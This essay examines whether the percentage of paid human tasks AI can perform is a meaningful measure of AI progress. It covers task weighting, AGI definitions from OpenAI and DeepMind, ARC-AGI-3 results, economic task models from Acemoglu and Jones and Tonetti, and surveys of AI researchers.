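# Is the share of paid human tasks AI can perform a meaningful measure of AI progress?

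## What a percentage of tasks measures, and which definitions of advanced AI rely on it

Forecasters, AI companies and economists often describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a percentage of paid human work. Such a figure is a task share, meaning the percentage of a stated list of paid human tasks that AI can perform, or does perform, under stated conditions. Most outsiders find task shares easier to understand than scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), because almost everyone has some feel for how much half of all paid work is. Several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also use task shares. AGI has no agreed meaning, but people use the term for AI that is roughly as capable as humans in all areas. Surveys of AI researchers include questions about the limiting case, in which machines can do every task or every occupation.

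The practice of counting tasks comes from labour economics. Economists who study automation once asked which occupations machines would take over. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* describes how they have since moved to studying tasks, because the same technology can affect tasks within one occupation quite differently. For example, software may take over a bookkeeper's invoice entry but never the work of persuading an angry supplier not to cancel an order.

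The usual list of tasks is O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which has about 19,000 tasks for about 900 occupations. Its *Task Statements* file links each task to an occupation and labels it core or supplemental. Workers and occupational experts rate tasks by importance, relevance and frequency. These ratings don't measure hours, and employers mostly pay for jobs rather than single tasks, so weighting the list by time or money requires estimates.

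### Four choices behind one number

Take a small firm that pays for four kinds of work each week.

| Task | Hours | Hourly wage | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 6 | $30 | $180 |
| Bookkeeping | 4 | $20 | $80 |
| Negotiating | 10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Repairs | 20 | $20 | $400 |

Suppose AI can do only the drafting and the bookkeeping. That is two of the four tasks, or 50%. Those two tasks take up 10 of the firm's 40 hours, or 25%, and $260 of its $1,660 wage bill, or about 16%. All three figures are correct, and they differ only in the weights, meaning how much each task counts.

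The task share is (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), where n is the number of tasks on the list, aᵢ is 1 if AI can do task i and 0 if it cannot, and wᵢ is the task's weight. The weight is 1 for every task if all tasks count equally. Otherwise, it is the hours spent on the task or the wages paid for it.

Weighting every task equally makes the result depend on how finely each job is divided into tasks. If the firm lists negotiating as three tasks (preparing an offer, bargaining and settling the terms) instead of one, AI's share by count falls from 50% to 33%, or two tasks out of six, though the AI has got no worse. The shares by hours and by wages stay the same, because the three tasks together still take 10 hours and cost $1,000. Weighting by wages makes the result depend on pay rates. If the negotiator's rate doubles to $200 an hour, AI's share of the wage bill drops from 16%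 to about 10%, again with no change in the AI. Weighting by hours avoids this problem, but it counts an hour of surgery the same as an hour of stacking shelves.

Anyone computing a task share also has to decide what quality, reliability, cost and amount of human help are acceptable when saying that AI "can" perform a task. Suppose the AI's drafts are usable only after a manager has read them through. If AI must do the whole task alone, drafting no longer counts, and the firm's figures become 25% of tasks, 10% of hours and 5% of wages. Or suppose the AI keeps perfect books but costs $200 a week to run, while the firm now pays $80. The AI can do the bookkeeping, but the firm has no financial reason to use it. Exposure ratings count any task that AI could help with or speed up, so they allow a large amount of human help.

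The date of the list matters as much. If the firm permanently hands drafting and bookkeeping to AI and stops paying people to do them, AI still does 50% of the tasks on the old list, but none on a new list of the firm's paid human tasks, which are now only negotiating and repairs. Real task lists also change. According to O*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release updated 218 occupations, with new data on emerging tasks for 49 of them. The database's update log, *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, records an earlier release that added drone-related tasks for 55 occupations. Two task shares from different years may therefore differ partly because the task lists differ.

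### OpenAI's "most economically valuable work"

The best-known definition of AGI is implicitly a task share. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" limits human help, and "outperform" sets a bar for quality. The definition does not cover cost, unless outperforming includes being cheaper.

"Most" is harder to interpret. A system that can do everything in the four-task firm except negotiate covers 75% of the tasks and 75% of the hours, but only 40% of the pay. It does most of the firm's economically valuable work if we measure work by hours, but not if we measure it by wages. The phrase "economically valuable" perhaps fits wages better, but hours are also a natural reading.

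The word "work" is no clearer. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects to a related definition because it is unclear what counts as economically useful work. The percentage also depends on when the list of work was made. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines now do most of what those people did all day, so machines perform most of the work on a list from several centuries ago. But nobody says that tractors and combine harvesters do most of today's work, because food became cheap, people found other things to do for pay, and the list changed.

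Another option is to update the list of tasks as the economy changes. AI would then count as AGI only if it could still do more than half of the valuable work after the economy had adjusted to it. This definition excludes the tractor, but it can also make an important technology look minor. Someone in 1800 who asked what share of the 2025 economy consists of mechanised farming would get a tiny number, and might conclude that it would matter as little as top hats. Similarly, if software did all desk work at almost no cost and only manual work kept its price, AI's share of economic value might look small even though AI had transformed the economy.

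Freezing the list avoids this problem, but fifty years of gradual improvements in ordinary software might then pass the halfway mark on the 2026 list without anyone wanting to say that AGI had arrived. This is a real objection to using a frozen list to define AGI, but a much weaker one to using it to measure progress, since a measure of progress should register gradual improvements. A frozen list therefore seems better for tracking AI, provided that its date is given next to the percentage.

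For some years, a lot of money depended on OpenAI's phrase. Microsoft, which has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 according to Fortune (2025), had a contract that would end its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes the stated aim as keeping Microsoft from misusing such a system. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI early.

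In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the agreement kept wording close to the charter's and added that the systems must be able to generate about $100 billion in returns for early investors. An accountant can apply that test, unlike the charter's, but it is a poor measure of what AI can do. Competition might push prices so low that a system doing half the world's paperwork earned very little, and a company might reach $100 billion by selling advertising.

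The terms changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Less now depended on that decision, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI came first. But if the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft could lose its rights to OpenAI's research methods early, which would otherwise last through 2030.

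Under the terms in force since 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI continues to share revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes those words to mean that the clause no longer applies, which seems right. The two companies had strong reasons to define the phrase precisely, but they first attached a sum of money to it, then appointed judges, and finally signed a contract that does not depend on it. Public accounts of the dispute describe no method for counting the work at any stage.

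### Defining AI by its historical impact

A definition of advanced AI can focus on economic consequences without listing or weighting tasks. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy's term "transformative AI" is an example. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. This definition is hard to apply before such a transition happens, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across it misunderstood it.

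Karnofsky saw the vagueness and added a more detailed version, under which AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of several descriptions. One of these is a task share, which requires AI to be able to do, without human help and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs "and/or over 50% of total world wages". This is more specific than OpenAI's charter because it fixes the list of tasks, says how to weight them (by jobs or by wages, since the "and/or" allows either or both), rules out human help and specifies the cost. It is about as well specified as a one-sentence task share can be, and forecasters at Open Philanthropy later built models on shares of this kind.

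The other descriptions on his list, however, show how task shares can mislead. One is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then transforms the world. Scientists are a small part of the workforce, so an AI that replaced all of them and nobody else would score a low single-digit percentage by hours or wages. It might still matter more than one that took over half of all clerical work. The share weights tasks by the hours or wages they account for today, so it can miss the importance of work whose results reshape everything else.

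### Definitions that start from abilities

Many researchers prefer definitions of advanced AI that don't start from paid work. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented "Levels of AGI", a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that grades AI by how well it performs compared with people and how wide a range of tasks it handles. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the framework's six performance levels, which run from level 0, no AI, to level 5, superhuman AI that outperforms every human. Level 4 requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The chess computer Deep Blue reached that level, but only at chess, and no general system had reached it when Morris and colleagues wrote.

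They had two objections to economic definitions. First, much of what people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, has no well-defined economic value. Second, a system produces economic value only when someone deploys it, and law, ethics or custom may keep a capable system out of use. The second objection is a good one against a $100 billion profit test but rather weak against a task share, which can count tasks AI is able to do even if nobody has deployed it to do them. The first has more force. A list of paid tasks would include a nanny reading to a child but not a father reading to his own child.

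The grades also show how well an AI performs a task, which a task share leaves out. In the formula above a task scores 1 or 0, so an AI that drafts slightly better than the firm's clerk gets the same score as one that drafts better than any living lawyer. However, the top of the scale is hard to test. The OECD objects that outperforming all humans at everything is too abstract to measure in practice. DeepMind's own researchers also seem to have found measurement lacking. Their follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

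Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had by then produced an actual score in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of mental abilities on which psychologists base nearly all major IQ tests. They measure these abilities by giving AI systems the sorts of tests that psychologists give to people.

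The ability profile may show why AI fails at a task, which a task share does not. If AI cannot negotiate, for example, the task share counts negotiation as zero whatever the cause. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, describes the profile of the systems in its 2024 and 2025 sources as "jagged": they were strong in areas that depend on knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. That deficit could explain a failure to negotiate, because a negotiator needs to remember earlier meetings.

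The ability score still depends on the four choices. Someone has to choose which abilities to include, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) observes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities that are part of the wider theory. An AI could therefore get full marks and be unable to do any of the firm's repairs, which take up half of its hours. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. An AI that is perfect at nine abilities and entirely lacks the tenth scores 90%, even if the missing ability is forming memories, without which a person would struggle to hold most jobs.

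*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this problem by replacing the plain average with a family of averages set by an exponent. The lower the exponent, the more heavily weak spots are penalised. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, which is 90% in the example. An exponent of 0 gives the geometric mean, which is zero if any single ability is missing. The meaning of "can" is also unsettled. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises the ability definition for not stating whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

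François Chollet, the computer scientist who devised the ARC series of tests, thinks no list of existing skills captures intelligence, because what makes people intelligent is how quickly they pick up new ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first gave the games to about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

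Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 games and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% under a second set-up, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, and it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the higher score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize did not make the same declaration, and pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

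A task share over a fixed list cannot capture learning speed, which plausibly matters a great deal because new tasks keep appearing. Still, the 37-point gap between the two Astra scores again depends on what "can" requires. Efficiency here means the number of moves in a game, and the score leaves out the cost of the 62.7% run, about $26,000, which an employer would ask about first.

The OECD makes the most direct case against using tasks as the unit. Tasks number in the thousands or tens of thousands, too many for a policymaker to take in, and most require several abilities, which AI may have to very different degrees. The OECD therefore rates AI on nine scales, covering abilities such as language, reasoning, social interaction and physical skill. Each scale has five levels, and AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. Where no good tests exist, experts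 use their judgement. The published ratings date from November 2024 and are no guide to the AI of late 2026. The argument for the method is less dated, because human abilities change little from decade to decade. A scale based on them doesn't have to be tied to a particular date, which is a real advantage over any list of jobs.

Defenders of the task share reply that employers pay for work such as contracts and boiler repairs, not for fluid reasoning, so only a measure based on such work bears directly on wages and output. The OECD partly concedes the point when it notes that its indicators do not predict whether AI will replace human workers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lends the reply some support. It reports that the same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the tests that the company classes as professional work. The gap is weaker evidence than it might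 seem, since the two tests have different pass marks and neither is a sample of the economy, but it does show that near-perfect performance on a test of learning leaves much uncertain about performance at work.

The reply is therefore correct but incomplete. A wage-weighted task share can express what AI can do as a sum of money. In the four-task firm, that sum is $260 a week, the most the firm could save on its current wage bill if the AI cost nothing to run. Scores for memory or for learning new games can't be converted into a figure like that. But the $260 doesn't measure how much more the firm would produce with ten hours freed up, which depends on how drafting and bookkeeping combine with the negotiating and repairs that people still have to do.

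## What economic theory says follows from a given share

Economists usually approach that question with the task model of production, whose standard form comes from Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo. A firm, or a whole economy, makes its output by combining many tasks. Either labour or capital (machines and software, including AI) performs each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Automation means that capital takes over tasks that labour used to perform. If yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and all tasks matter equally, output is

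Y = (y₁^r + y₂^r + … + yₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ = 0, firms need tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs wheels and frames, and extra wheels are worthless without extra frames. If σ is between 0 and 1, firms can vary the proportions but still need some of every task. If σ is above 1, a firm can do without a task if it has enough of the others. Two economists who agree that AI can do half of all tasks may therefore predict very different economic effects because they assume different values of σ.

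### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the model to estimate what AI would add to the US economy within ten years. For small improvements, a result known as Hulten's theorem lets him ignore σ. The productivity gain is just the affected tasks' share of GDP times the average cost saving on them:

20% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those profitable to automate × 14.4% cost saving ≈ 0.66%.

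Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output from a given amount of labour and capital. The 0.66% gain is for the whole decade. GDP rises more, by between 0.93% and 1.56%, depending on how much firms invest in response.

The 20% comes from exposure ratings that Eloundou and colleagues produced with the help of GPT-4. Acemoglu counted a task only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it, and he weighted occupations by their wage bills. The 23% comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues that covered only computer vision. Acemoglu had no such figure for other kinds of AI, so he applied this one to all of them, which he concedes is "not an innocuous step". He estimated the saving by averaging the results of two experiments, one in which ChatGPT-3.5 sped up short writing tasks by 40% and one in which an AI assistant sped up customer service by 14%. The average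 is a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour is about 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so total costs fall by 14.4%.

One objection is that these inputs hold AI's abilities fixed at about their 2023 level. Acemoglu tried a scenario in which computer vision gets 10% cheaper every year, which raises the 23% to 30% and the final estimate to about 0.9%. But he thought his estimate was more likely to be too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear measure of success. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder to learn because the right answer depends on the patient's history, and nobody keeps a large, clean record of which diagnoses were correct, so an AI would mostly learn to imitate the average doctor. He assumed that savings on hard tasks would be about a quarter as large, which lowered his estimate to 0.53%. Distinguishing easy tasks from hard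 ones is sensible, but the one-quarter figure is a guess, and speed-ups from early chatbots are a poor guide to the AI of late 2026.

Other economists think Acemoglu counts too few tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel redid his calculation with different inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the same task model and cites the same ratings study, but sets the ceiling on tasks that AI could automate at 40% to 80%. If we replace Acemoglu's 4.6% (20% × 23%) with that range and keep his cost saving, the gain becomes 5.8% to 11.5%. Both figures are called a share of tasks, but Acemoglu's is a ten-year forecast and the 40% to 80% is a ceiling.

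The estimate also leaves out new products and better science. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that large gains might arrive in years 10 to 15, just outside the estimate's window. Acemoglu replies that scientific advances on the necessary scale are unlikely within a decade. He leaves out new products and tasks because they are hard to measure, the industry is putting its effort into automation and making money from personal data, and the most useful ones may require new institutions. The difficulty of measuring their effect is a reason to leave it unestimated rather than count it as zero. The other reasons are forecasts, and anyone who rejects them should also reject the 0.66% estimate.

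### Bottlenecks

Multiplying a share by a saving works only for small changes. For large ones, the result depends heavily on σ. Suppose every order at the four-task firm needs drafting, bookkeeping, negotiating and repairs in fixed proportions, and AI does the drafting and bookkeeping for free. If the staff can all switch to negotiating and repairs, an order that took 40 hours of work now takes 30, so the firm can fill a third more orders. If the clerk can't do either, the firm fills no more orders than before and gains only the $260 a week.

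More generally, suppose AI does a share s of the working hours at no cost and everyone moves to the tasks that remain. Each unit of output now takes only 1 − s as much labour, so output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s).

Output doubles at s = 50%, rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises output far more than going from zero to 50%. At 100% the formula breaks down, because something other than labour, such as energy, land or computing power, then limits output.

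Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. If tasks can substitute for one another a little, the factor becomes 1/(1 − s) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ) when workers can move between tasks, but only σ/(1 − σ) when they cannot. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, while Acemoglu's preferred value is 0.5. The table assumes that people initially did all the tasks and were equally productive at each.

| Share automated | Fixed proportions, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay |
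|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 7.2 times |

So if AI can do 90% of tasks, output could nearly triple or rise 27-fold, even with the same σ. Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones and Tonetti apply the workers-stay version, which assumes displaced workers do no other work, to the US economy. At σ = 0.3, unlimited free software, which accounts for about 2% of GDP, would raise GDP by less than 1%. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth. These figures are so low partly because of the assumption about displaced workers.

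The best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of the income of US private business has fallen from about 4.3% during the dot-com boom to 3.0%. The model predicts this for σ below 1, because when a task becomes abundant, the fall in its price outweighs the extra use. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. This explanation seems convincing for the computers of the past fifty years, but less convincing for an AI that can make that decision itself.

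With σ above 1, the bottleneck disappears. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes a calculation by the economist Matthew Barnett, who had GPT-4o sort tasks by whether people could do them remotely. About 34% qualified, and he assumed AI could automate those. If AI makes the remote workforce a thousand times larger, output rises 300-fold at σ = 10, but only 1.5-fold to 3-fold at σ = 0.5. Barnett's evidence on substitution comes from the pandemic, when many people took their work home. That seems a weak basis for a high σ, because an accountant working from home is still doing accounting, and more accounting can't replace nursing.

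### A rising share without faster growth

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how the share has changed in the past by asking ChatGPT to list tasks that American businesses had needed for decades and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one. In the private business sector, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These estimates are uncertain, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call the exercise a "heroic measurement". But if the figures are even roughly right, the share more than doubled while US income per person kept growing at around 2% a year.

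In their account, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year on their estimates. But these improvements help less and less if firms stop automating new tasks. Had American firms automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, or 57% if σ is only 0.1. A rising share was therefore essential to growth, even though it never caused a sudden increase in growth.

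For the future they simulate two cases. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person. (Infinite income means that the model has stopped describing anything, but growth would be very fast before that.)

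In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also cites modelling by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon the share gets close to 100%, which a figure for a single year can't settle.

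### New tasks

The historical series uses a fixed list of tasks that all existed at the start. Jones and Tonetti count later inventions as new ways of doing those tasks. Tilling the soil, for example, goes from hand tools to an ox and plough to a GPS-guided tractor. By 2023, people still did only 19% of the tasks on the list. If no new tasks had appeared in the meantime, an AI able to do half of the paid human tasks of 2023 would raise the automated share of the list by only about 10 points.

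New tasks also appear, but the bottleneck formula leaves them out. In the formula, all displaced workers move to the old tasks that remain. The four-task firm might instead use its ten free hours to start a telephone advice line. It would fill no more orders than before, but its customers would have a new service that is not counted in a share of the old tasks.

In Acemoglu's model, new tasks for people always raise wages and may raise productivity by more than automation does. But some new tasks can be harmful. He gives a speculative example in which manipulative advertising, addictive social media and an arms race in computer security add 2% to GDP while making people 0.72% worse off. Nobody can list the useful new tasks in advance, and he says in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, "I don't think we know those yet." Jones and Tonetti are less enthusiastic about new tasks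 in principle, because in an economy of weak links each additional essential task can hold up the rest.

### How forecasters use the share anyway

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asks how long AI will take to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, so the list of tasks stays fixed, and he includes the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber making sense of what he sees under a sink. A task counts only if AI can "readily" automate it, meaning that doing so would be profitable and firms could reorganise their work for it within a year, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as driving might take AI past 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world.

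To get a duration, he first guesses how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it takes to train AI that can perform 100% of the tasks than AI that can perform 20%. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then simulates how long developers would take to achieve that increase. With human investment alone, it takes about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and the economy as it takes over tasks cuts this to 5 years. Running the model many times with different plausible inputs gives a median of about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth taking more than 12.5.

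Davidson acknowledges that the share is hard to observe, that the economy's tasks change, and that his measure leaves open the cost at which AI performs them. He estimated that AI at the time could do under 1% of cognitive tasks because its market was worth at most about $100 billion a year, while the world paid about $50 trillion for human labour. That inference is shaky, since a capable system may earn little while firms are still working out how to use it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson forecasts capability and use separately. He expects AI to take about 3 years to go from being able to do 20% of the tasks to being able to do all of them, but firms to take about 10 years to go from using it in 20% to using it in more than 95%, assuming that AI does what people want.

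*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, also converts computing power into a fraction of tasks automated, then simulates the resulting economy. More computing power lets AI do more tasks and lets firms run more "digital workers" on each. Labour normally limits growth because firms can build machines but not people. In GATE, firms can in effect build labour too, and AI substitutes perfectly for human workers once it can do every task. GATE holds total factor productivity constant, so AI affects output only by adding digital workers. In Davidson's model, a rising share of automated tasks also speeds up the research that raises the share further. A 50% share would therefore lead to different forecasts in the two models.

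### The case for automating everything

Barnett and two of his co-authors on GATE, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, founded the start-up Mechanize in 2025 with the stated aim of automating all work. They treat the world's total wages as the size of their market, which is $50 trillion a year on Davidson's round figures. They also expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary jobs across the economy rather than from automated research. The bottleneck formula supports them in one respect, because if most of the gain comes with the last few percent of tasks, an industry that stops at automating 90% forgoes most of it.

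Acemoglu had argued the opposite before the company existed. He thinks AI could achieve much more by giving electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information when they need it, so they can take on harder problems, and that the industry's interest in replacing people hinders this. His argument is about which technology to build, so a forecast that full automation would be very productive doesn't refute it.

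Other critics ask how people would live without wages, and the theory gives them some support. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share of income rises to 100% if machines can do every task, but if even a few essential tasks always need people, it eventually falls to zero and workers receive almost everything. Besiroglu has answered that people also live on rents, dividends and government benefits. But most people own little that pays rent or dividends, so his answer depends heavily on benefits, which the task model does not cover.

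## What researchers and raters say when asked

Most of the shares in these models come from somebody's judgement. Acemoglu's 20% depends on ratings of individual tasks, and Davidson's estimates begin with a guess. Researchers also collect such judgements on a large scale. They ask AI experts when machines will be able to do all human work, or they have people (or AI models) mark which tasks on a list AI could help with.

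### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its 2,778 participants had all recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals, and each received randomly assigned questions.

A total of 1,714 people answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", again meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply. Both groups were instructed to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and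 to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Both milestones are task shares of 100%. The choice of weights doesn't matter at that level, because AI that can do every task scores 100% by count, by hours and by wages. So these two milestones should be easier to forecast consistently than any share between 0% and 100%. The table shows the year by which the researchers as a group gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

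| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, and perhaps earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. The two groups were assigned at random, so they probably didn't have very different views about AI. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but the survey contains several clues.

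Researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance of it happening within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, though both were ways of asking for the same information. This difference can't have created the gap between the two milestones' dates, because the survey used both formats for both milestones, but it may have widened the gap. People who saw the second format usually gave no probabilities for anything more than 50 years ahead, so a date like 2116 depends partly on the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence that it is 69 years long.

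Another difference is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL group may have allowed for wars and pandemics, but that risk can't explain much of the early gap between the forecasts. The researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, but FAOL didn't reach 10% until 2037. Few people expect a catastrophe in any particular four-year period, so if the risk of disruption were the cause, the forecasts would start close together and drift apart.

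The questions each group answered just before seem more important. The FAOL group first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They were then asked to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to forecast when that would happen. The HLMI group instead considered four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Respondents expected all but six of the 39 to be feasible within ten years. Since both milestones require machines to do everything, the date depends on the hardest case, and only the FAOL group had been asked to think about that case.

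Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and predicted when AI would actually replace workers, since "full automation of labor" sounds like something that has happened to the workforce. But Davidson estimated that most of the adoption process would take about 10 years, so this would explain only part of the gap unless respondents expected adoption to be extremely slow.

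Finally, "task" may suggest something short and well specified. The negotiator at the four-task firm prepares offers and settles terms, but she also notices that a supplier is in trouble and decides to call him without being asked. A respondent could easily think of preparing offers as a task and noticing the trouble as part of the job. If many respondents did that, the HLMI forecast covers a narrower range of work than its wording implies. This reading, combined with the effect of the earlier questions, looks like the best explanation. AI Impacts could test it by asking the HLMI group to name the hardest task they can before they give a date.

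The researchers' forecasts for specific tasks were steadier. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier by 13 years for HLMI and by 48 years for FAOL, but by only one year on average for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys. This is partly because most of those tasks were expected soon, which left less room for change. Still, the forecasts for specific tasks are probably a more reliable guide to what AI researchers think than the forecasts for HLMI or FAOL.

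### More recent surveys

Researchers would probably give earlier dates today than they did in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which both experts and people with strong forecasting records had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is a view about policy, but it suggests that they expect AI to matter sooner than ninety years from now.

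*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked people directly about a task share. It found that 5% of US workers, but over half of the staff at the AI company Anthropic, thought AI could do 80% or more of their "current work" by 2030. This question has an advantage over questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because people know what their own job involves and the word "current" fixes the set of tasks.

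The two groups may not disagree about AI as much as these figures suggest. An AI company employs many programmers and no roofers, so both groups could be right about their own jobs. The difference was smaller on a question about AI in general. When asked whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults said yes. Many Americans evidently think AI could make such a discovery and still be unable to do most of their own work.

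### "GPTs are GPTs"

Exposure ratings avoid forecasting the distant future by asking about one task at a time. The most influential ones come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. (The second "GPTs" stands for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity.) They applied a three-level rubric to the tasks in O*NET:

- A task is directly exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality.
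- It is exposed with added software if the model alone could not do this, but a program built on top of the model could.
- Otherwise it is not exposed.

Human raters and GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, each labelled the tasks. The human raters knew language models well, but most did not work in the occupations they were rating. About 15% of tasks were labelled as directly exposed. Including tasks at the second level of exposure raised the share to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's.

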